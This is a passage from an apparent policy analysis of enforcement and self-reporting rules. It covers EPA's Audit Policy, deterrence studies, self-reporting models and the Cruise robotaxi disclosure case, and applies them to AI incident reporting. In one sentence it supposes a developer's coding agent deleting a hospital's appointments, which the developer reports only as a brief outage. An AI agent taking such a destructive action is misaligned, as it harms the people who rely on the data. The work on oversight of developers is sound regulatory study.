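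In an online appendix, Blundell and colleagues use a simple example to explain why a regulator might start gently. A plant has a violation in the first period and can invest to fix it before the second. A fine in the first period punishes the plant before it has had time to act. The regulator can instead threaten a second-period fine that applies only if the plant has not invested. If the threatened fine is large enough, the plant invests and the regulator never has to collect it.

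However, escalation gives plants too little reason to avoid a first violation. This may be acceptable when one small release does limited harm. But escalation is a poor way to treat an AI developer that knowingly conceals a grave incident, because the harm may be done before the regulator has any earlier violation on record.

### One mill's fine and its neighbours

A regulator can also affect firms it has not punished. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large US pulp, paper and paperboard mills. Each mill reported its discharges of suspended solids and oxygen-depleting organic matter every month, so the data included violations even when no inspector had visited.

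Shimshack and Ward found that after a state regulator fined any mill, the chance that a mill in that state would violate its limits fell by about 64 percent in the first year and about 27 percent in the second. They controlled for production, season, inspections and lasting differences between mills. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the state's other mills, and the difference was not statistically significant. Economists call the effect on other firms spillover deterrence.

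Most fines were small for a paper company. They averaged $48,000, and one was only $500. A fine 10 percent larger reduced violations by only about 1 percent more, so the regulator's willingness to impose a fine seems to have mattered more than the size of the fine.

The study covered 44 formal but non-monetary sanctions, such as administrative orders and notices of noncompliance. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from these on the sanctioned mill or on others. An extra inspection reduced violations, but by much less than an extra fine.

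This challenges the enforcement pyramid, which relies on mild measures for most cases, but it doesn't show that warnings are useless. With only 44 cases, the study could have missed a modest effect, and it didn't test whether warnings work better when the regulator regularly follows up with fines. An AI developer will presumably take a formal notice more seriously if it has recently seen the same regulator fine a competitor.

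The size of the effect also calls for some caution, because it comes from 24 fines imposed by only eight of the 23 authorities in the study. A state that starts fining mills may also be getting tougher in other ways, and some fines may have followed an unusually bad period that would have ended anyway. Only a little over 2 percent of mills were in violation in an average month, so a two-thirds reduction means one or two fewer violators per hundred mills.

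A later EPA study also found substantial deterrence of this kind in industries including petroleum, steel and chemicals. An EPA literature review suggested, though not conclusively, that the effect fades over time and has limited reach. Shimshack and Ward assumed that mills responded only to their own regulator. If AI developers do the same, they may learn little from a fine in California about what the European AI Office would do.

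### Who gets the extra inspection

Blundell and colleagues could not test the value of extra inspections, but an experiment in India did. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for plants in the treatment group and had to assign the extra inspections at random.

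Compliance in the treatment group rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues thought this was because the extra inspections were poorly targeted. When the regulator's staff chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year but might make ten visits to those they expected to be the dirtiest. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues (2014) analyzed 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator and found that the regulator imposed most of its costs on extreme polluters, which random inspections were less likely to reach. The average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as one in the control group.

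Duflo and colleagues estimated the value of the staff's judgement by combining the experiment with a model of how plants and the regulator behave. In their simulations, the inspections that staff chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment directly supports the finding that extra random inspections did little, but the threefold difference also depends on the model.

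The regulator got this benefit from discretion even though it had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and the study found that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. A new AI regulator would have even less information. It could send inspectors to developers with earlier disclosure failures, but that would miss any developer whose failures nobody had discovered. Some random inspections would still be useful, even if they changed behaviour little, because they would show how often developers not under suspicion were hiding incidents.

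### Measuring emissions and detecting incidents

The paper mills had to report every month whether or not they had broken a limit, so a missing report was easy to notice. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills skipped reports strategically. They also checked whether mills reported more pollution in months when an inspector visited, which would have suggested under-reporting in other months, and found no significant difference. This check was imperfect because inspectors had to discuss their plans with managers beforehand, and a mill could have cut its emissions for the visit.

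An AI developer has to report an incident only when it knows that one has happened, so its silence may mean that it failed to notice one. AI has no equivalent yet of the continuous emissions monitors in some factory chimneys. A regulator also cannot easily add up the harm from different incidents, the way Blundell and colleagues did for six pollutants by converting them into dollars of damage.

Poor detection would also weaken escalation. If inspections in Harrington's example revealed only half of all violations, plants in the high-scrutiny group would comply only if it cost them at most about 111, down from 352.5. The threshold would fall this far because the expected fine would halve and some violators would also pass an inspection and return to the low-scrutiny group as if they had complied. The plant whose compliance cost is 200 would therefore never comply.

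A duty to report known incidents can discourage developers from looking for them, because a developer doesn't have to report what it hasn't found. Heyes describes how factories can similarly make violations harder to find by adding clean areas for inspectors to sample or choosing equipment that is hard to inspect. In his model, more frequent inspections encourage firms to do this, while more thorough ones discourage it. This suggests that AI regulators should examine the logs of a few systems closely instead of sending every developer a monthly questionnaire.

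AI developers would therefore need a duty to detect incidents as well as report them. A developer would have to monitor its systems, keep logs, and file regular returns even when it found nothing. Each return would state how much activity the developer had monitored and how many alerts it had investigated. The regulator could penalise a missing return without proving that an incident had happened, and could inspect the monitoring before anything went wrong.

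It could also test the monitoring with staged incidents. If a developer's system caught 80 out of 100, it would probably be missing about a fifth of real incidents too, so 40 detected incidents would suggest a true total of about 50. This estimate works only if the staged incidents are about as hard to detect as real ones.

AI regulators could check a violator's past conduct more easily than pollution inspectors, who usually cannot go back and measure what left a pipe last year. Cason and Gangadharan describe a tax experiment in which discovering a violation led to audits of either earlier or later years. People complied less when the extra audits covered only later years, because they could cheat until an auditor caught them and then report honestly while the extra audits lasted. Auditing earlier years removed that option. An AI regulator that finds one concealed incident could examine the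 developer's logs from earlier months, provided the developer had to keep them.

The Texas refinery had to resolve every outstanding violation before it could leave high-priority status, and it improved its monitoring in the process. An AI regulator could make better monitoring an explicit condition. A developer that had concealed an incident would stay under closer scrutiny until it had corrected its past reports and its monitoring had passed a test. If the regulator required only a few months without reported incidents, the developer could qualify by detecting fewer of them.

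## The US discount for firms that report their own violations

The Clean Air Act system put pressure on plants after regulators had caught them. The EPA has also tried to learn about violations it would otherwise miss. Since 1995, its Audit Policy has offered to reduce or waive penalties for firms that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. According to EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), which sets out the current terms, about 670 organisations had reported actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities by October 1999. By 2020 the total was nearly 28,000 facilities, according to EPA figures quoted by the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor.

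### What the Audit Policy offers

The EPA divides a civil penalty into two parts. One recovers the economic benefit, the money a firm gained by breaking the rule, for instance by putting off the purchase of a filter. The other, called the "gravity-based" part, is the punishment. A firm that meets nine conditions pays none of the gravity-based part, and a firm that meets all but the first condition pays a quarter of it.

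| Condition | What the firm must do or show |
|---|---|
| 1. Systematic discovery | It found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system |
| 2. Voluntary discovery | It did not find the violation through monitoring that a law, permit or order required |
| 3. Prompt disclosure | It told the EPA in writing within 21 days, or sooner if another law sets a shorter deadline |
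| 4. Independent discovery | It came forward before an inspection, a complaint, a whistleblower's report or imminent discovery by a regulator |
| 5. Correction | It fixes the violation, normally within 60 days, and remedies any harm |
| 6. Prevention | It agrees in writing to take steps against a recurrence |
| 7. No repeat violation | It had no closely related violation at the same facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its facilities in the past five |
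| 8. No excluded violation | The violation caused no serious actual harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or settlement |
| 9. Cooperation | It gives the EPA the information needed to judge its eligibility, and hides or destroys no evidence |

The 21 days begin when anyone who works for the facility, however junior, knows enough to make a prudent person suspect a violation. This makes it harder for a firm to claim that it realised late than it is for a mine operator under the 15-minute deadline. If a firm is unsure whether it has broken a rule, the EPA advises it to report anyway and let the regulator decide.

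Under the second condition, a firm gets no discount for violations it found through compulsory monitoring. It can still get the discount if the law required it to report the violation once it knew, so a similar discount could work alongside mandatory reporting of AI incidents. But if an AI regulator copied this condition and also required developers to monitor their systems, most of the incidents found by that monitoring would not qualify for the discount.

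Under the fourth condition, a firm loses its claim to the discount if an employee tells the government first, so every employee who knows about a violation gives the firm a reason to report it quickly.

The EPA also generally does not recommend criminally prosecuting a firm that meets conditions two to nine, although it may still recommend prosecuting individuals. This protection does not cover a firm whose senior managers knowingly took part in violations or whose management practices conceal them. The Department of Justice makes the final decision on whether to prosecute.

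The EPA has rarely used the exclusion for serious harm. It had never done so by 2000, and did so fewer than a dozen times between 1995 and 2020. One case involved a release that forced people nearby to evacuate, and another an employee's death. Either the EPA reads the exclusion narrowly or firms with serious violations seldom come forward. An AI regulator would need to be careful with such an exclusion, because it removes the reward for reporting the incidents that the regulator most needs to hear about. The EPA softens this effect by allowing some credit for good faith under its other penalty policies.

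The Audit Policy is guidance, so it gives firms no legal rights, and the EPA may depart from it in a particular case. Some companies wanted a binding regulation because it would be more predictable, but the EPA preferred something it could easily amend. A firm considering a report therefore has to judge how far it can rely on the policy.

### When reporting costs less than silence

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large such a discount should be. In their basic model, someone can gain a benefit b by doing something harmful. A violator that reports itself pays a sanction r for certain, and the regulator does not investigate it. If it stays silent, the regulator investigates with probability p, always discovers the truth and imposes a sanction s. Silence costs ps on average, so a violator that cares only about average costs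 will report when

r ≤ ps.

It will commit the violation in the first place only if b is at least as large as the cheaper of r and ps. If the regulator sets r equal to ps, a violation costs as much on average as it did without the discount. The same firms therefore commit violations as before, but now they report them. (Kaplow and Shavell assume that a firm tells the truth when the two costs are equal. A real regulator would set r slightly lower.)

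The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to investigate firms that confess. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms have broken a rule, and the regulator investigates a fifth of all firms at $10,000 each, which costs $2 million. If the 200 violators report themselves, the regulator can investigate a fifth of the other 800 for $1.6 million and deter violations just as well. Early reports can also limit the damage, such as from a toxic spill.

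The two costs are equal when the discount is s − r, or s(1 − p). If the regulator would discover one hidden violation in five, the discount should be 80 percent. The discount should shrink as discovery becomes more likely. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a criminal who confesses after the police have gathered substantial evidence. The Audit Policy follows this principle crudely, because a firm can qualify for the whole discount the day before an inspection begins but usually for none of it the day after.

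By the same formula, a 75 percent discount makes reporting worthwhile only if the probability of detection, p, is at least 0.25, assuming the firm would pay the full gravity-based penalty if caught. The threshold is higher if the regulator also recovers the firm's economic benefit. Suppose the gravity-based penalty is $1 million and the firm gained $200,000 from the violation. With the 75 percent discount, the firm pays $450,000 if it reports. If it stays silent, it pays p × $1.2 million on average, so it reports only if p is at least 0.375. With the full waiver, a firm that reports pays only the $200,000 it gained, and the threshold falls to about 0.17.

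The EPA could encourage more reports by letting firms keep the $200,000, but this would weaken deterrence, because a firm could break the rule, confess and still be better off than competitors that had obeyed it. The EPA compares recovering the economic benefit to charging interest on late taxes.

Kaplow and Shavell thought that many actual discounts were too small, given how unlikely discovery often was. They also noted that firms may misjudge the chance of discovery or fail to realise that they have broken a rule. Failed investigations also lower the chance of discovery. If a regulator investigates 40 percent of silent firms but misses half of their violations, the detection probability is 0.2, and the sanction for reporting has to be low enough to reflect that.

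### Costs that the regulator does not impose

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a firm that reports pays only the sanction. A real firm may also lose customers, face lawsuits and have to take a product offline. If D stands for these other disclosure costs and L for everything the firm would lose if someone exposed its concealment, the condition becomes

r + D ≤ pL, or L ≥ (r + D)/p.

L, the developer's total loss if it is caught, includes the penalty for concealment as well as lawsuits and lost business. Suppose that an AI developer would pay a $0.5 million sanction if it reported an incident, that reporting would cost it another $20 million in other ways, and that it has a 0.2 probability of being caught if it stays silent. The developer will report only if being caught would cost it at least $20.5 million ÷ 0.2 = $102.5 million. The regulator can try to lower that threshold in several ways.

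| Change | Loss needed to make reporting worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | $102.5 million |
| Waive the sanction for reporting | $100 million |
| Halve the other disclosure costs | $52.5 million |
| Double the detection probability to 0.4 | $51.25 million |

A self-reporting discount does almost nothing to encourage AI firms to report incidents, because the sanction is not the main harm they suffer from reporting. The discount is useful when penalties are large compared with the other consequences of disclosure. That may be true of a paperwork violation at a chemical plant, but not of an incident that would frighten an AI developer's largest customers.

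The fine could be smaller than $102.5 million, because the developer would probably incur the original $20 million of disclosure costs anyway if concealment came to light. That leaves $82.5 million for the penalty and any extra damage from having lied. If the loss came two years later, L would have to be about $160 million, because at the cost of capital that Scholz assumed, the loss would count for only about 64 percent of its face value.

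Reducing the other disclosure costs may hurt people outside the firm. Some US states have tried to encourage audits with privilege laws, which keep audit reports out of legal proceedings, or with immunity from penalties. The EPA opposes both. It argues that privilege hides the cause and extent of a violation from the people it harmed, who may need that information. An AI regulator could reasonably keep a first report confidential while engineers fix a vulnerability, but permanent secrecy would lower the developer's costs partly by stopping victims from recovering their losses.

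### The decision to look for violations

The reporting inequality assumes that the firm already knows about its violation. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, considered the earlier decision about whether to look for violations. Monitoring employees prevents some offences but also produces evidence of the rest, which makes the company more likely to be punished for them. If the second effect is large enough, a heavier penalty can lead the company to monitor less.

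Suppose that a firm without audits commits ten violations a year, the regulator discovers one in ten, and each discovery brings a $1 million fine. The firm expects to pay $1 million a year. Audits would cut its violations to six, but the audit records would raise the chance of discovery to one in two. The firm would then expect to pay $3 million a year, despite committing fewer violations. Doubling the fine would increase the difference from $2 million to $4 million.

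If the regulator cuts the fine by 75 percent for reported violations, a firm that has already done the audit should report all six, because reporting them costs $1.5 million and hiding them costs $3 million on average. But a firm that hasn't done the audit expects to pay only $1 million, so it is still better off not auditing. If the regulator waives the whole fine instead, the audit is worthwhile as long as it costs less than $1 million and the firm has little economic benefit to repay. This is a good reason for the Audit Policy to reserve its full waiver for violations that firms discover systematically.

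The EPA cites a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse in which more than half of corporate respondents said they would expand their audits in exchange for lower penalties. This is weak evidence, since the respondents did not have to follow through. More than 90 percent of those that already did audits said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did, which suggests that the threat of inspection was already encouraging them to look.

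A regulator can also penalise the failure to monitor. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares strict corporate liability for employees' wrongdoing with reduced liability for companies that run compliance programmes or report offences, and favours regimes that combine the two. A duty on AI developers to detect incidents would fit such a regime.

### What prompts firms to report

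In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested whether enforcement leads firms to use the Audit Policy. They built a comprehensive data set of disclosures under the policy and found that regulated facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently experienced one of several enforcement measures, including inspections. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (2007), a draft of their next study, cites earlier research that also linked inspections to disclosure.

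The reporting inequality predicts this if an inspection makes managers think the next violation is more likely to be discovered. There might also be simpler explanations. Regulators tend to inspect facilities where they expect problems, and those facilities have more violations to report. An inspection may also alert managers to a rule they didn't know they were breaking. Whichever explanation is right, the finding counts against the idea that a discount can replace inspections, since the firms that used the discount tended to have recently come under pressure from regulators.

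Facilities were also more likely to report where they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed. This is a difficulty for the EPA, which opposes the immunity laws. Immunity brings in more reports by reducing the risk of punishment for reporting, but it also weakens deterrence, because a firm that commits a violation can then confess with less risk of punishment.

### Whether self-reporters improve

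A firm that reports its own violations may intend to reform or may only want less scrutiny. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) compared self-reporting facilities with others. Regulators took self-reports as a sign that a facility was policing itself well and moved enforcement resources elsewhere. The self-reporting facilities also improved their compliance and environmental performance on average, so the lighter treatment seemed justified.

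The average combined facilities with different compliance records. In the 2008 working-paper version, Toffel and Short found that abnormal events releasing toxic pollution declined among self-reporting facilities with clean records, but they found no evidence of a decline among those with a history of problems. A voluntary report was therefore a fairly reliable sign of how a firm with a good record would behave later, but it was little help in predicting the behavior of habitual violators.

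Toffel and Short could not randomly assign facilities to report their violations, so the Audit Policy may not have caused the improvement they found. A new manager, for example, may have decided to clean up a plant and reported its old violations as part of that effort. A regulator can still use self-reports to decide which firms to inspect less, but it can't assume that persuading firms to report will improve them. A research summary on EPA's website says that studies of the Audit Policy suggest it does not improve compliance rates. Both findings could be true if the firms that come forward improve but are too few to change the overall rate, or if they would have improved anyway.

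Short and Toffel later studied Clean Air Act facilities from 1993 to 2003 and found that they were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves if regulators watched them closely and if they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* summed up the result as "regulators' watchful eyes more than their shaking fists". Combined with *Coerced Confessions*, this suggests that a threat can make a firm report a violation without making it change its behaviour afterwards. It also suggests that inspecting self-reporters less is risky, because close observation helped make them keep their promises.

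### Confessing to trivia

Critics of the Audit Policy argue that firms use it to report violations that hardly matter. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that firms disclosed with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, and many involved reporting or record-keeping. Pfaff and Sanchirico questioned whether the EPA should present the number of disclosures as proof of success.

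The comparison is somewhat unfair to self-reporters. Inspectors look for serious violations, so the ones they find will be worse than average. The Audit Policy also excludes the most harmful violations, and some paperwork is important. If a plant fails to tell the local fire brigade which chemicals it stores, the omission can become dangerous in a fire. The lack of serious disclosures is still informative, because the reporting inequality would predict it. A minor violation brings few lawsuits and little bad publicity, so a discount on the penalty can easily make reporting worthwhile. For a serious violation, the losses from lawsuits and bad publicity may be far larger than any penalty the EPA can waive.

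Trivial reports do more harm if they lead to lighter scrutiny. Records of US hazardous-waste enforcement show that facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected later, and that those with poor records benefited more than those with good ones. Yet Toffel and Short found no sign that disclosure predicted improvement among facilities with poor records. A plant with something to hide could report a labelling error and get fewer visits. That would be an easier way to avoid close scrutiny than in Harrington's model, where plants had to comply first.

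Kaplow and Shavell's work includes a remedy for this. In an extended version of their model, violations differ in seriousness, and a firm can admit to a lesser one than it committed. The regulator prevents this by continuing to investigate firms that report minor violations. If r is the sanction for the violation a firm reports, R is the sanction for reporting the most serious violation, and s is the maximum sanction for lying, the regulator should investigate with probability

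(R − r)/(s − r).

Suppose that s is $1 million, R is $200,000, and a minor violation costs $50,000 to report. The regulator should investigate 20 percent of firms that report nothing and 150,000/950,000, or about 16 percent, of those that report a minor violation. It need not investigate firms that admit the most serious violation. Reporting a minor violation should therefore only slightly reduce a firm's chance of being investigated.

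This result is relevant to partial and misclassified AI incident reports. The developer whose coding agent deleted a hospital's appointments might report only a brief service outage. If that report made the regulator much less likely to examine the agent's logs, it would be an easy way to hide the deletion. The regulator can remove that advantage by giving a discount only for the facts a developer discloses, and by checking minor reports almost as often as it checks developers that report nothing.

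### A discount with less enforcement behind it

In June 2026 the EPA's website still offered the terms set in 2000. Firms now submit most disclosures through an online system that processes routine cases automatically. Kirkland's *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations* reported that the agency's inspector general found in 2022 that the EPA lacked adequate controls to ensure its screening identified ineligible disclosures and serious concerns such as criminal conduct or imminent hazards. Automation suits minor violations, but a firm could use the same system to describe a serious violation as a routine one.

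The EPA has since put more emphasis on voluntary disclosure. Sidley's *EPA Memo Emphasizes “Compliance First” Enforcement Approach* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes a memo directing staff to seek the quickest and most economical route to compliance, including through incentives for audits and self-disclosure. This resembles the base of the enforcement pyramid. Some EPA staff doubted that the agency would still use the higher levels. One said the guidance would "stop all meaningful cases in their tracks" (Bogardus, 2025, *Trump EPA preaches ‘compliance first.’ Does that mean enforcement last?*). *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, September 2026) describes a broader retreat by the EPA from protecting clean air and water.

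If firms expect less enforcement, the same discount will attract fewer reports. Suppose the chance of discovery and punishment falls from 25 percent to 10 percent. With the 75 percent discount, a firm that reports still pays a quarter of the gravity-based penalty, but a firm that stays silent now pays only a tenth on average. The EPA would have to raise the discount to 90 percent to make reporting worthwhile again, and would then deter the original violation less.

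## Cruise: a robotaxi crash and an incomplete account to regulators

The EPA's discount distinguishes only between firms that report a violation and firms that hide it. Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, fell between the two after one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023. Cruise contacted its regulators within hours and sent one of them a complete video the same day, but it did not tell them, in speech or in writing, that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Four agencies sanctioned the company. The case is useful to AI regulators because the car's software made the harmful decision and the company held most of the evidence.

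### The crash and what Cruise knew

At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman crossing at Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began pulling the car out of traffic. The car drove about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph, with the woman underneath.

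The most detailed account of what happened next comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that investigated for Cruise and General Motors. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a state regulator in January 2024. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but they did not interview the regulators.

A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two or three car lengths from where the car had finally stopped. At 3.45 a.m. Matthew Wood, an engineering director, worked out from the car's data that it had moved with the woman underneath, and posted this in a chat channel that 77 employees had joined. More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6.00 where the dragging was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6.45. By then staff also had a 45-second video of the dragging from nine cameras.

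Cruise therefore knew about the dragging before it met any regulator, but some of the people who spoke for it did not. The chief legal officer said he was unaware of it when he went into a meeting with one regulator, and the paralegal who wrote the first federal report said he was unaware of it at the time. The EPA's 21-day clock starts with any employee's reasonable suspicion, so a company could less easily use the excuse that whoever signed the report did not know.

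### What Cruise told each audience

Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise executives spent the night trying to correct the coverage, and Quinn Emanuel concluded that their fixation on doing so shaped everything they told the government.

| Audience | What Cruise first said or showed | How the audience learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A video that stopped around the moment of impact, and a statement that the car stopped immediately | A *Forbes* article on 6 October, quoting a local politician |
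| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | A call at 10.30 a.m. on 3 October, with a video that failed before the dragging | The complete video, which Cruise sent at 1.40 p.m. that day |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A meeting at 11.30 a.m., with a video whose contents both sides dispute | Another government agency |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | A phone call at about 12.30 p.m. that did not mention the dragging | By 19 October, when Cruise sent the complete video with its written answers |
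| City transport, police and fire officials | The complete video at 3.30 p.m., played several times | The video itself |

Cruise's press team made an honest mistake when it drafted the statement to reporters just after midnight. Senior leaders then learned the statement was wrong, discussed correcting it and decided not to. The press team kept giving it to reporters well into the afternoon.

Cruise planned to play the video for regulators and wait for questions. Before the NHTSA call, a company lawyer described the car's second movement as the "Biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case somebody asked about it. During the call, Wood's home internet connection failed repeatedly, and he paused the video at the impact and never resumed it. Nobody from Cruise described the rest. Afterwards, a team member marked the prepared question "Not discussed".

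The DMV meeting is the most contested. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended remembered showing the complete video, one agreed with the DMV, and a forensic examination of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played or tried to play the whole video, but that connection problems might well have kept the DMV from seeing the dragging. The dispute matters less than it seems, because nobody at Cruise claimed to have told the DMV about the dragging.

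The city officials saw the video without interruptions, noticed the second movement, asked for replays and got direct answers. One Cruise employee, who was also seeing it for the first time, described the moment as a "jolt of lightning". Other officials were given the same presentation but missed this information because of internet problems. A regulator can avoid this risk by requiring a written account of the material facts.

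### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise sets out the version then in force. A company had to report a covered crash within one day of receiving notice of it, file an update on the tenth day, and file another update the month after it learned anything material. Each report had to describe events before, during and after the crash.

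Cruise's one-day report, filed at 2.37 p.m. on 3 October, described the collision but not the dragging that followed. For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were "any updates to this incident" and specifically whether there was any news of the pedestrian. A colleague who dealt with the police replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that there was no news of her medical condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and told NHTSA that there were no updates. No lawyer checked the report. Cruise first described the dragging in a report under the order on 3 November, after General Motors pressed it to.

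These reports were mainly partial disclosures, one of the five kinds of disclosure failure. However, the press statement had become false, and the claim that there was nothing to update was in effect false too. NHTSA had the video throughout, but an agency that receives many crash reports needs the written account to decide which videos to study.

### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, errors of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. Its best argument is that Cruise gave the video to NHTSA and city officials on the first day. A company trying to deceive the DMV would have been foolish to give it to other agencies that could pass it on, as one of them did.

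There is also evidence on the other side. Some employees recalled hearing that a colleague who attended the DMV meeting was relieved that officials had not noticed the dragging, and one remembered the phrase "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel accepted that two senior employees had felt relieved, but reasoned that this did not prove a plan to deceive. Even so, the relief suggests that people at Cruise knew the DMV had missed something important, and they had ten days to point it out before they sent the video.

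In November 2024 Cruise admitted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion. A company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission is weaker evidence of intent than a verdict would be. But Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, which had good reason to prefer a finding of incompetence.

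Ayres and Braithwaite praised companies that pay independent lawyers to publish an account of their misconduct, and the report still did much of what they hoped for. Its hour-by-hour record embarrassed Cruise's leaders, and prosecutors gave the company credit for publishing it. The report is more reliable on who knew what than on why they kept quiet. SFist (2024) reported that the CPUC rejected calls for an independent investigation.

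### Four sanctions

| Date | Agency | Legal basis | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | State rules on unsafe vehicles, misrepresented safety information and unreasonable risk to the public | Immediate suspension of two driverless permits, with no end date |
| June 2024 | CPUC | Section 5378(b) of the Public Utilities Code, up to $7,500 a day | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | Federal vehicle safety law, which treats each day of non-compliance as a separate violation | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
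| November 2024 | U.S. Department of Justice | Criminal charge of providing a false record to NHTSA | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The DMV suspended Cruise's commercial service and driverless testing permits, citing safety and disclosure grounds for both. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) adds that Cruise could still test with a safety driver. Before applying to have the permits reinstated, Cruise had to explain why it had not shared complete data and what it had changed. It could request a hearing, but the suspension would continue in the meantime. KQED reported that the CPUC also suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers.

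Cruise initially offered to pay the CPUC a fine of $75,000. An administrative law judge asked why the company should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had not given the full details, or $112,500 in total (CPUC ruling, January 2024). At the hearing, Cruise's president raised the offer to that amount "without missing a beat", according to Local News Matters. Since Cruise was willing to increase the penalty by half on the spot, the amount probably did not worry the company much.

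NHTSA's order required Cruise to meet with the agency every 90 days and report its mileage, software updates, known traffic violations and safety measurements. The order lasted two years, and NHTSA could extend it by one more. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

Prosecutors could revive the charge if Cruise broke the terms of the deferred prosecution agreement, which included a safety compliance programme and annual reports. They charged only the company, whereas in the Upper Big Branch case people went to prison for falsifying records and lying to investigators. One reason the prosecutors gave for leniency was that the employees Cruise had identified as responsible had left the company.

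### The fines and the cost of not driving

The three fines total $2,112,500. According to SFist, Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million in compensation, almost four times as much.

The suspension was far more expensive than the fines, although its cost is hard to isolate. Two days after it began, Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere, then recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. In December 2023 it announced it would cut 24 percent of its staff. EVMagz reported that General Motors later planned to put $850 million into Cruise as it resumed testing, about 400 times the total fines. That money would have paid for development as well as recovery, so it indicates the scale of the business at risk rather than the loss from the suspension.

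In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. The suspension probably contributed, since Cruise lost more than a year while its rival Waymo kept operating in San Francisco. But robotaxis were already an expensive bet, and General Motors might have withdrawn anyway, so the loss of the business should not be attributed entirely to the incomplete report. The withdrawal also came less than three months after NHTSA's consent order, so nobody can say whether two years of closer scrutiny would have improved Cruise's reporting.

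### The enforcement pyramid in reverse

Temporary suspension is the fifth of the six layers in Ayres and Braithwaite's example, above warning letters, fines and prosecution. Cruise lost its permits 22 days after the crash, and the fines and the criminal charge followed over the next 13 months.

The DMV had taken smaller steps before the suspension. After an earlier crash with a fire truck, it had asked Cruise to halve its fleet, InsideEVs reported, though that request concerned the cars' driving, not disclosure. After the October meeting, it asked Cruise in writing for a complete video. On 13 October Cruise showed officials a longer recording, but without the camera angles that showed the dragging most clearly. They objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video that day. Three days later, officials told Cruise that it had misled them. Cruise then had a chance to explain itself, but it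 received no formal warning that its permits were at risk. Executives heard about the suspension the evening before, through a political consultant.

The agencies also had no common scale for penalties. The CPUC and the DMV have overlapping authority over robotaxis, yet the CPUC fined Cruise $7,500 a day for the omission while the DMV halted its driverless service. NHTSA and the Justice Department then separately penalised Cruise for the same two written reports. A company could not have predicted the total penalty from any one agency's rules, and it is unclear whether the later agencies considered what Cruise had already lost.

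All three fines were only for disclosure failures, while the suspension covered both the incident and the failure to disclose it. The driving fault led to a recall and a software change, and police found the Nissan's driver most at fault.

### Was the suspension proportionate?

The best defence of the suspension is that the cars were still dangerous. On 3 October Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they could fix the software. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it, and the chief executive called the crash an extremely rare event. Driverless cars with the same fault stayed on the road for three more weeks. If the DMV had known about the dragging on the first day, it could have decided for itself whether to ground the cars. The omission therefore put the public at risk, though nobody else seems to have been hurt in the same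 way.

Cruise also had several chances to correct the record. Its engineers presented a chart of the car's movements shortly after noon on 3 October, but nobody phoned the DMV afterwards. Braithwaite would escalate when a firm makes no genuine effort to comply, and leaving a regulator with a false impression for ten days is hard to describe as such an effort. The suspension was also only partial, because Cruise could still test with safety drivers.

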